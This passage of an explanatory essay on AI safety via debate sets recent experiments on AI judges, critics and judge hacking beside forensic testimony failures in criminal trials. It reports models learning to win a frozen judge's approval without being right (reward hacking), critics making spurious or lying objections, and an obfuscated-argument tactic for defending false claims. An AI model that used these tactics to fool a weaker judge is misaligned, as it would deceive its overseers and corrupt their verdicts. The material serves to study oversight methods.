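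The rule also has a mathematical justification. In Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes, repeated halving exposes the lie only if the judge can read the result at each halfway point. In a much larger calculation, a dishonest debater can describe the halfway result only loosely and change the description depending on which half the opponent attacks. If the opponent can question copies of the debater, it can ask each for one digit of that result without revealing which half is under attack. The debater must then settle on one result or contradict itself. Barnes and colleagues report a proof that this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check.

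The proof assumes that the honest debater knows whatever its opponent knows, including how the copies are likely to answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by making the two debaters copies of the same model. Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers proposed two alternatives for them. One is to replay the debate from an earlier round when an answer seems to have changed, which requires good faith. The other, which they had not tested, is to keep a teammate out of the room to answer in place of the debater's earlier self.

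They reported that the rule seemed to help in several practical examples, but they did not measure its effect on judges' accuracy. They also thought debaters might still defeat it by mixing evasion and inconsistency. Elasky and colleagues later found that rebuttal rounds added nothing, but their debaters gave speeches and did not question each other's copies, so that finding does not settle whether the rule helps.

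The rule works much better against evasion than against sincere error. Timothy Dixon, the analyst in Dotson's case, might have given the same 11% figure no matter how many copies of him a lawyer had questioned. Consistent answers would establish what he was claiming, but refuting it would still require someone who knew about masking.

It could also hurt honest debaters. Barnes and colleagues suggested letting the questioner ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. Suppose the copies of a dishonest debater give one meaning 60% of the time and the other 40%. The chance that both meanings appear in ten answers is more than 99% (1 − 0.6¹⁰ − 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.994). But an honest debater that misstates its position only 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A judge who sees only one good answer and one bad one from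 each debater can't tell them apart, but a judge who sees all ten can distinguish a 6–4 split from a single mistake.

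## When the judge is the weak point

An opponent can find an error, state it clearly and still not be believed, as happened to Gerald Davis's expert. Several experiments from 2026 examine when the judge of an AI debate will similarly reject a correct objection.

### Judges who start with the wrong answer

In the experiments on short stories, the judges had no opinion about the answer before the debate began, but jurors and users of AI systems often have one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, tests whether a debate can move judges who already have an opinion towards the truth. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. For example, somebody who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably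 also think that American policy on them in the 1970s only concerned exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market.

Each participant chose one of two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Some participants had a consultancy instead, and others discussed the debate in groups. About half the participants in each condition began with a false belief about the general topic. The experiments produced 507 human judgments.

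| How people judged | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, after a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Alone, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Alone, after a debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| By majority vote, after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| By vote weighted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate group's rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but less impressive than it looks because the group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing alone would have raised its score to about 50%, which is more than half of the gain. The consultancy group started near 50%, so guessing would not have given it a similar gain. The debate group finished about nine points ahead of the consultancy group, but still chose the false statement 42% of the time, after an opponent had spent three turns arguing against that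 statement.

Confident judgments were more reliable. When Carro and colleagues pooled individual judgments made after debates, 61.3% were right. Among judgments with a confidence of at least 85, 75% were right, but only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. A developer could reward debaters only when the judge is confident, but would have to discard most of the verdicts. That might work until the debaters learned to make judges confident. Even without training, the consultants raised people's confidence but did not improve their accuracy.

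The results for AI judges were mixed. Most of these models already answered most questions correctly without a debate, so a debate could help them less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debate gives the false statement as much space as the true one, which may mislead a judge that would answer correctly on its own but cannot counter a stronger model's arguments.

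Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief. After a debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in this condition rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the judges had instructions both to keep their assigned view and to change it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its view may have been following the first instruction.

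### Panels of judges

Criminal courts usually ask a group to decide, and the highest human scores in the experiment came from votes. Carro and colleagues produced these votes by combining answers that individual participants had already given, so the result is not independent confirmation that debate works.

The arithmetic of voting explains both its appeal and its danger. If three judges are each right 57.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right

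0.576³ + 3 × 0.576² × 0.424 ≈ 0.61,

or about 61% of the time. With seven judges the figure is about 66%. But if each judge is right only 45% of the time, a majority of three is right about 43% of the time and a majority of seven about 39%. Voting magnifies whatever tendency the judges share. A technique that fools slightly more than half of them will therefore fool a large panel more reliably than it fools one judge.

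Adding more AI judges helped little. Carro and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they went from three AI judges to seven. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) combined the votes of three small language models, which were only 0.06 of a percentage point more accurate together than the best single model. These judges could see the correct answer and were already about 89% accurate, so there was little room for improvement, but combining their votes would have helped more if the models had made different mistakes.

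Discussion after the debate did not help people either, although it had helped the mock juries that heard about the rat studies. Participants who deliberated in small groups were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% of the time after discussing it.

Discussion among copies of the same AI model tended to spread the majority's view, whether or not it was true. In panels of three, a judge that was alone in having the right answer changed it 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge that was alone in having the wrong answer. When Carro and colleagues required the panel to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

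Panels made up of different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and a lone dissenter became more likely to give way when wrong than when right. These judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from using different models. For now, collecting each judge's verdict separately and counting the votes seems to be the safest panel design, and it costs less than a discussion.

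### Style that moves a verdict

A judge with no prior belief can still respond to the wrong features of an argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories whose culprits were known. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each stated the facts that supported its accusation, argued its case, and then replied to the other. They could interpret the evidence differently but could not invent any.

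The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which uses early information to influence how people take what follows
- verbosity, which adds length and an extra supporting reason
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- jargon that sounds expert but adds no information.

They applied each of the four techniques to the true accusation in two debates per story and to the false accusation in two more. With one unaltered debate for each of the four stories, this made 68 debates. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named a culprit.

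On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win 50 verdicts in 100 would win about 59 if it used one. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. Each technique appeared in only about a quarter of the altered debates, so none of these estimates was statistically significant on its own, and the experiment doesn't show which techniques worked.

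Liu and colleagues also chose the debates for their potential to sway a reader. Six language models judged each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed the other way. They rewrote debates that failed this test. Ordinary rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect than techniques selected this way. However, the selection is a realistic guide to what trained debaters might do, since training also reinforces whatever persuades the judge.

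In these debates, the researchers rewrote one side's text but left the other side's unchanged, so nobody pointed out the fallacy or put the jargon into plain words. A live opponent might have reduced the effect. The participants' answers weakly support this. Those who could later say which side had used a technique had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to find fault with it.

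Participants were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% of the time when it came second. That looks like a larger effect than any of the techniques had, but the true accusation always came first in the same two stories and second in the other two, which may have been harder to solve. A better test would present every story in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with their debates.

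The techniques helped true and false accusations alike, so they do not necessarily favour liars. If both debaters are equally persuasive, their effects may largely cancel out. The risk is greater when a debater has a weak case and can gain more from presentation than from evidence.

### Training against a fixed judge

Liu and colleagues told their models which techniques to use. A debater in training can discover them without instructions, because the training reinforces any behaviour that wins the judge's approval. A model is judge hacking when it learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of learning to be right.

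In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues measured whether a critic prevents judge hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it. Each round of training worked as follows:

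1. As the solver, the model reasons in private and then writes out a solution and a final answer.
2. As the critic, the same model reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all of this and votes eight times, independently, on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour. The critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
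5. The training software adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded solutions and critiques more likely. The judge is frozen, meaning it never changes.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model without a critic, so the judge saw only the solution. They used the correct answers only for measurement, except in one further run that rewarded correct answers directly. That run gives a rough upper limit on what a perfect judge could achieve.

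Without a critic, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. An invented example shows how the reward can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose 70 of a solver's 100 math solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, for an average reward of 0.72. Later the solver writes more persuasively but still gets 70 right. The judge now accepts 67 of the right solutions and 24 of the wrong ones, so the average reward rises to 0.91.

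To detect this, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the judge's verdicts always agree with the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. If TP and TN are the numbers of right solutions accepted and wrong ones rejected, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong solutions accepted and right ones rejected, it equals

(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

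In the example, it falls from 0.61 to 0.25. In the real training runs, it fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

Although the judge itself was unchanged, the text it read changed as the solver trained without a critic. The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, its checking became more superficial, and it began to accept claims that the solver had not justified.

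| What supplied the reward | Highest accuracy on unseen problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between an ordinary judge and a perfect one ((74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6)). This percentage is uncertain because the perfect judge's score comes from a single run. The researchers also counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which made them overconfident about the difference.

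The gain of two percentage points is small, and the stability probably matters more. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then declined, but with one it stayed near its peak. A developer who has the correct answers can stop training when accuracy peaks. On tasks such as open-ended research, where an AI judge would be most useful, nobody has the answers, so training would continue past the peak without anyone noticing. However, training with a critic was slower, partly because half of the training went into the critic's role.

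Another experiment suggests why judge hacking develops so readily. When the researchers trained the solver on only a fifth of the problems, its mathematical skill carried over less well to new problems, but its ability to win the judge's approval suffered less. They think this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, so the solver needs to learn a successful trick only once, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics.

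### Why the critic needed a word limit

A critic can hack the judge too. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues write in their summary of the work that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. If a critic wins whether or not the solution is right, right and wrong solutions earn nearly the same reward, and the solver has almost nothing to learn from.

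The critic's role also gave it an advantage. It wrote after reading the solution, so it could attack whichever step looked weakest and win by making that one step look doubtful. The solver had to prepare for every possible attack and get the judge to accept the whole chain of reasoning.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words restored the balance, and accuracy was similar under all three. The limits applied only to what the judge could see, so the critic could still reason privately at length. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

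A 150-word limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. One sentence is enough to point out an arithmetic slip, but explaining a gap in a long proof may take a page. The limit therefore keeps out some valid objections along with empty rhetoric. For problems whose errors take longer to explain, developers would need a judge that is less easily swayed by length.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and used the known answers to train only the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. It could evidently learn to recognise wrong answers, but it had trouble getting the judge to agree. The researchers do not know whether the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too erratic for the critic to learn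 from.

Letting the solver rebut the critic helped when the judge was very weak. The critic had swayed the weakened judge with invented quotations, but a rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to the level the ordinary judge reached without one. The solver answered the critic's bluffs with capital letters and accusations. With the ordinary judge, a rebuttal made no difference.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because the developer eventually keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt, but a real defence lawyer may not knowingly make false statements to the court. A lying critic would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to use debates to check a finished system's answers.

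The critic's own training may have been essential. Kenton and colleagues report that critics that did not train alongside the solver did no better than no critic, and neither did debates that could end in a draw. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who generated many candidate arguments and kept the best ones as an easier substitute for training. In that experiment, critiques improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. It remains unclear whether a developer needs a critic that trains alongside the solver or just a competent one.

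### A critic that learned to denounce everything

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate in that experiment too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. In debates where the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution at first and condemn it at the end, when the solver could no longer reply.

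The solver could improve even while the judge was rejecting more and more correct solutions, because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. The differences between their rewards therefore matter more than the average. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most good work but still rewards correct solutions more often. The solver stops learning only when the gap between those two rates disappears.

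Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve. To leave room for improvement, they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and did not need to limit the solver's reasoning. They think these differences explain the better result.

One plausible reason is that a critic needs real errors to find. If 35 of 100 solutions are wrong, the critic can earn substantial reward by exposing them. If only five are wrong, almost all of its possible reward comes from persuading the judge to reject correct work. The critic could therefore become less honest as the solver improves, unless it is also rewarded for conceding.

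The word limit could also explain part of the difference, and nobody has varied these features one at a time. The outcomes may be more similar than they seem. In both experiments, the critic received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and it learned to object to correct solutions. Those objections often won a majority of the votes with Wells and colleagues' weaker judge, but seldom did with Kenton and colleagues' ordinary judge.

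### Better judges

If the outcome depends on the judge's ability, developers could look for a better judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models against a range of judges, without critics. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were less deeply fooled by the end. With only twelve pairings, Wang could not separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of its lead over the model in training. Even the best judges came to accept about half of all wrong answers.

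Asking a second judge may not help much, because the same errors can fool both. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own verdicts and found that its wrong answers became more convincing to models from other companies too. A panel of three different models still accepted more than half of those wrong answers, even though all three had to agree.

The judge did reject nearly all the wrong answers when it had to work out and commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was given. This precaution takes little effort when the judge can solve the question, and the grade-school mathematics in Zhou's main experiment was well within its ability. But debate is meant for questions beyond the judge's ability, where its own answer would often be wrong and it would reject correct solutions that disagreed with that answer.

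### Analysts whom juries believed

A forensic analyst's career can work somewhat like training against a fixed judge. Joyce Gilchrist, whose altered records helped send Curtis McCarty to death row, joined the Oklahoma City police laboratory in 1980. By 1993 she had worked on roughly 3,000 cases (Yardley, 2001). Time's *When The Evidence Lies* reports that she consistently received good evaluations, was named the police department's civilian employee of the year in 1985, and became a supervisor in 1994. Her ability to sway juries earned her the nickname "Black Magic".

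At McCarty's first trial, in 1986, Gilchrist testified that the hairs showed he "was in fact" at the crime scene, according to the Innocence Project's *Curtis McCarty*. That claim went far beyond what hair comparison can support. The case made her a star with the police and prosecutors, according to AltWeeklies' *Prosecution Witness Put Under the Microscope*. Two years later, Oklahoma's highest criminal court overturned the conviction, partly because of witnesses' testimony and improper forensic procedures. A second jury also convicted McCarty, and the laboratory later promoted Gilchrist.

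In this case an opponent exposed bad testimony and a court accepted the objection, but the correction did not affect the analyst's rewards. Gilchrist could have her testimony rejected on appeal and still keep the approval of the people who decided on her pay and promotion. In AI debate, the verdict determines the reward, so the solver immediately loses part of its reward when a critic wins.

In April 2001, an FBI report found that Gilchrist had misidentified evidence or given improper testimony in at least five of eight cases, according to the ACLU (2001). In May, Jeffrey Pierce left prison after DNA tests showed that he had not committed the rape for which a jury had convicted him in 1986, partly on her testimony. The police department dismissed her in September for reasons that included flawed casework and "criticism from court challenges", according to the Berkeley Daily Planet's *Police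 chemist fired for shoddy work and misleading testimony* (2001). Gilchrist disputed the findings.

Fred Zain's career in West Virginia followed a similar course. He tested evidence for the state police from 1979 to 1989 and ran the serology section for the last five of those years. During that time he falsified evidence and testified about tests he had never performed, according to Prison Legal News' *Zain Fallout Continues* (1998). A defence lawyer who cross-examined him about what the result of such a test meant would have been arguing about a test that did not exist. In 1993 a county prosecutor asked the state's highest court to investigate the convictions (Miller, 1993, *In Re an Investigation of the West Virginia State Police Crime Laboratory*).

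Juries resemble the frozen judge in that each new jury started without knowing how the same analyst had persuaded earlier juries or which of those verdicts had been wrong. Gilchrist and Zain could therefore keep using whatever had worked before. A defence lawyer could in principle have collected their old transcripts, but was preparing a single case against an analyst with years of practice.

The comparison has limits. People know about these two careers because they ended in scandal, and there is no matching record of how laboratories treated cautious analysts, who may also have won promotions. Zain's colleagues also worked under much the same incentives. *In Re Investigation of the West Virginia State Police Crime Laboratory* (Miller, 1994) reports that the West Virginia court examined their work and found no evidence of a pattern of intentional misconduct. Rewards for convincing testimony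 evidently do not turn every analyst into a fraud. An analyst's professional standards may withstand those rewards, whereas training changes the AI system itself to fit them over thousands of verdicts.

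## Errors that both sides share or cannot locate

Even an able and willing opponent can fail to expose an error. If both sides believe the same falsehood, neither thinks to dispute it. An opponent may also be sure that a long argument is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step, and so have nothing specific to show the judge.

### The Brandon Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from a bag of detonators and circulated it through Interpol. An FBI computer searched millions of prints and listed 20 possible matches, including one from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner concluded that Mayfield had left the print. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed.

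*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that the FBI learned on 13 April that the Spanish police laboratory had compared the prints and got a negative result. Two days later, before asking for the Spanish examiners' reasons, the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, a person whose testimony a court needs and who might otherwise disappear. Apart from the fingerprint, its agents had found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings.

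Mayfield's lawyers disputed the match. They chose Kenneth Moses, who had spent 27 years in the San Francisco police crime laboratory, from three names the FBI laboratory had recommended. Both sides then agreed that he would serve as the court's expert instead of the defence's. On 19 May, Moses testified that the print came from Mayfield's left index finger. He had found 16 matching points, places where a ridge ends or splits. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left jail the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

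The four experienced examiners all compared the same distorted image with the same unusually similar print, and the FBI's second examiner and unit chief already knew the first examiner's conclusion. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than four independent judgments would have been. If each examiner had an independent 1% chance of making this mistake, all four would make it once in 100 million cases. As many as ten points in the print on the bag fitted both Mayfield's and Daoud's prints. Searching so many prints made such a coincidence more likely. If only one person in 20 million had a print this close (an invented figure), a search of 40 million people would turn up two on average.

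After finding real similarities, the FBI's examiners began to see others that did not exist. They read clear features of Mayfield's print into blurred parts of the print on the bag. The upper left part of the bag print did not match his at all, and they explained it as a separate touch, perhaps by another finger. Spanish examiners rejected that explanation because the pressure was the same across the whole print. A rule requiring a minimum number of matching points would probably not have helped, because the FBI's examiners thought they had at least 15 and many supporters of such rules ask for 12.

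The opposing side had a lawyer, an expert and access to the print, and still confirmed the mistaken identification. In *Castro*, agreement between the two sides' experts had exposed bad evidence, but here it made bad evidence look stronger. A separate police force corrected the error. It had a better candidate to compare and assigned three teams to re-examine the print. Michael Wieners of the FBI laboratory recalled that his "heart sank" when he saw that the upper left part of the print matched Daoud's.

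The FBI has since tried to make second opinions more independent. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), FBI examiners must now analyse a crime-scene print and record what they see before they look at any suspect's print. The laboratory also adopted a procedure for blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know what the first concluded. These rules can stop one examiner's opinion from influencing another's, but they can't correct a mistaken belief that both learned in training.

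### Beliefs that a whole field shares

In December 1991 a house fire in Corsicana, Texas, killed Cameron Todd Willingham's three young daughters. Two fire investigators told the jury that the fire was arson. They relied on signs such as finely cracked window glass and burn patterns on the floor, which they took for traces of a poured liquid. Willingham's lawyers looked for an expert to contradict them, but the one they consulted agreed with the prosecution. The jury convicted Willingham in 1992, and Texas executed him in February 2004.

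Researchers had already begun to test these beliefs by burning buildings. In 1991, investigators in Jacksonville, Florida, set fire to a condemned house without liquid fuel. Within minutes the room reached flashover, the point at which heat ignites almost everything in it, and the fire left floor patterns like those that investigators attributed to poured fuel. Other tests showed that glass cracks in this way when it cools suddenly, as when firefighters spray it with water. The chemist Gerald Hurst explained the errors to Texas officials shortly before the execution, but they let it go ahead. A later review for the state's forensic science commission found no scientific basis for calling the fire arson. These findings remove the expert evidence that a crime took place, though they don't prove that the fire was accidental.

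A similar belief shaped many trials over infant deaths. For decades, doctors commonly testified that bleeding around the brain, bleeding at the back of the eyes, and brain swelling together meant that somebody had violently shaken the child. They called this shaken baby syndrome. In 2003 a Texas jury sentenced Robert Roberson to death for killing his two-year-old daughter. His own lawyer accepted that it was a shaken baby case and argued mainly about his intentions, so the jury never heard the two sides dispute whether a crime had occurred.

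Doctors now disagree openly about the diagnosis. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which has preferred the term "abusive head trauma" since 2009, regards it as well established, as do several other medical bodies. They say that, besides considering the three findings, doctors look for other injuries, compare the carer's account with the medical evidence and rule out disease before making the diagnosis. They also cite cases in which people confessed to shaking a child who had these injuries.

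The critics include pathologists and specialists in biomechanics, the study of forces on the body. They argue that infections, clotting disorders and short falls can produce the same findings, and that experiments with model infants have not clearly shown that shaking alone generates enough force. They also consider much of the supporting research circular, because doctors had used the disputed findings to decide which cases to count as abuse. They add that some people confessed after police or doctors told them no other explanation was possible. In 2016 a Swedish government agency reviewed the research and found too little reliable evidence to judge how accurately the three findings identify shaking. Supporters of the diagnosis objected that the agency had assessed a method they do not use.

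Courts are divided too. In 2008 a Wisconsin appeals court ordered a new trial for Audrey Edmunds because medical opinion had changed since her conviction. Texas's highest criminal court ordered one for Andrew Roark in 2024. In October 2025 it halted Roberson's execution and sent his case back to a trial court to consider the Roark ruling. In November 2025 the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of testimony that shaking alone had caused such injuries, because the prosecution had not shown that biomechanics specialists generally accepted the theory. Many other American courts still admit the diagnosis.

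Experts now disagree about the belief, so a defence lawyer can find some to dispute it before a jury. Roberson's lawyer in 2003 had much less expert disagreement to draw on. In both fields, courts had been admitting the testimony long before the belief was challenged. The challenge came largely from people who had not learned the belief as part of their job, such as chemists and engineers, or from experiments that could have shown it to be wrong.

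### Models that make the same mistakes

Two copies of one AI model have learned from the same data. If that data led the model to treat cracked glass as proof of arson, both debaters will make that error, and a judge built from a similar model may make it as well. The rules that Barnes and colleagues wrote for debates between people would make this problem worse. Judges were to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and therefore to treat as true any claim both debaters accepted. But an honest debater can be mistaken, so a judge following this rule would accept any mistake the debaters shared.

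Different models often make the same errors, which may limit how much it helps to use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models were both wrong on the first set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

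Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. That is discouraging for debate, because developers want capable debaters. However, some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independently trained models would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they guessed at random. Models that are right will also appear to share an error where the answer key is wrong.

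Kim and colleagues then used some models' answers to grade other models. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A critic would face the same difficulty when pointing out an error that the judge also makes, although the critic can argue with the judge.

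More recent work puts a number on what a panel loses. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. That looks low, but a standard formula for the effective number of independent judges gives

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

Ten judges provided about as much information as three or four independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better when the judges were treated as independent, but not when shared errors were taken into account.

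Using a different kind of judge may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models designed for grading decisions, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes, even when they put more effort into each answer. The researchers could not tell whether the correlation came from similar training, unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human graders.

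Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. For debate, a developer could do the same with the critic and the model it criticises. If both are usually wrong on the same questions, the critic's agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. Making one debater argue against a shared belief might help when the model has already learned contrary evidence, but it can't supply evidence that neither has learned.

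### A neutral investigator

Critics of adversarial trials often suggest assigning the search for truth to someone who represents neither side. Many European countries have some version of this inquisitorial system. In France, for example, an investigating judge handles the most serious cases and must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. Courts in such systems usually appoint the experts themselves.

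The law professor Keith Findley, a founder of the Wisconsin Innocence Project, criticised the American adversarial system in 2011. He argued that a contest between advocates is a poor way to find the truth when the state controls most of the evidence and each side has reasons to hide what hurts its case. He did not think inquisitorial systems had solved the problem, because an official investigator can also settle on a suspect too early. He favoured combining elements of both systems.

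Mayfield's case supports his caution, since Moses was a neutral expert and still made the same mistake as the FBI. A Dutch case shows that official neutrality doesn't guarantee disclosure either. In 2001 a court convicted Cees Borsboom of killing a girl in a park in Schiedam. Forensic scientists had doubted his guilt because of the DNA evidence, but the court did not learn of their doubts. He went free after another man confessed in 2004.

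A neutral AI investigator raises a more basic difficulty, because its honesty is uncertain. Michael and colleagues designed their experiment for experts who have access to the truth "but may not accurately report it". Developers would have little need for debate if they could already build an AI that investigated a question and honestly reported what it found. Until they can, telling a model to be neutral leaves the judge relying on that one source. A French investigating judge, by contrast, has a professional reputation to protect and is subject to a court of appeal.

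Neutral investigation may still help with problems that do not depend on honesty. Before a debate, a developer could have several different models work on the question without seeing one another's answers. This would resemble the three Spanish teams more than the FBI's second examiner, but it would not catch mistakes that all the models share.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can win even when the opponent knows the claim is false. In this tactic, called an obfuscated argument, the debater breaks the false claim into many plausible steps. At least one step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which.

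Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false. An opponent who picks a step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Even if the judge checks 20 random steps, there is an 80% chance of missing the false one. The opponent can only say that something is wrong somewhere, which is also what a dishonest opponent would say about a sound argument.

The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because honest explanations can be long as well. Nor is confidence in each step enough. If each of the 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

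0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that the whole argument is correct rises to about 90%. To know whether to accept the argument, the judge would have to distinguish a step that is 99% likely to be correct from one that is 99.9% likely, and few people can judge a claim about physics that precisely.

Factoring large numbers is a cleaner example. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product can be extremely hard, and RSA encryption depends on this. A quick test can show that the product is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that the product is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of those two claims is false. To identify which, it would need to know something about where the factors are, and being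 able to do this for smaller and smaller ranges would eventually reveal them.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a good judge, who could learn that finding factors is hard and that failing to find one proves little. They were more worried about ordinary physics problems, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying and saw no reliable way to tell these arguments from honest ones.

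A debater can defend a false claim F without knowing where the error in its argument lies. It chooses a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second part is wrong, and if A is false, the first part is wrong. The debater defends each part the same way, and after seven rounds it has split the argument into 128 small claims, only one of which is false.

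The researchers had built these examples themselves and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But the examples changed their view of debate. The original proposal had shown that perfect debaters could expose an error anywhere in an enormous argument. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a judge can't assume that a debater looking for a flaw would have found it.

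### Writing out every step

One response is to forbid arguments that the opponent cannot check in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proposed a protocol in which both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work. When each step has a definite answer, it works like this:

1. The first debater writes out every step of the argument, in pieces small enough for a person to check.
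2. The second debater reads all of it and names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, and its correctness decides the debate.

In the example with 100 steps, the opponent can check each step, find the mistake and direct the judge to it.

Many steps in a real argument have no definite answer. For example, a debater reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn might exclude one study as badly flawed, and reasonable people might disagree. The debater therefore states the probability that a person would call the study flawed, say 75%. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the debater wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

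The argument also cannot continue past an uncertain step without an answer. So that neither debater can choose a convenient answer, each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43 and the result is 0.43. Since 0.43 is below 0.75, the argument continues as though the study were flawed.

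Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this way without doing much more work than the original task required, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the version with uncertain steps, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. The proof assumes that small changes in people's opinions about individual steps do not greatly change the final answer.

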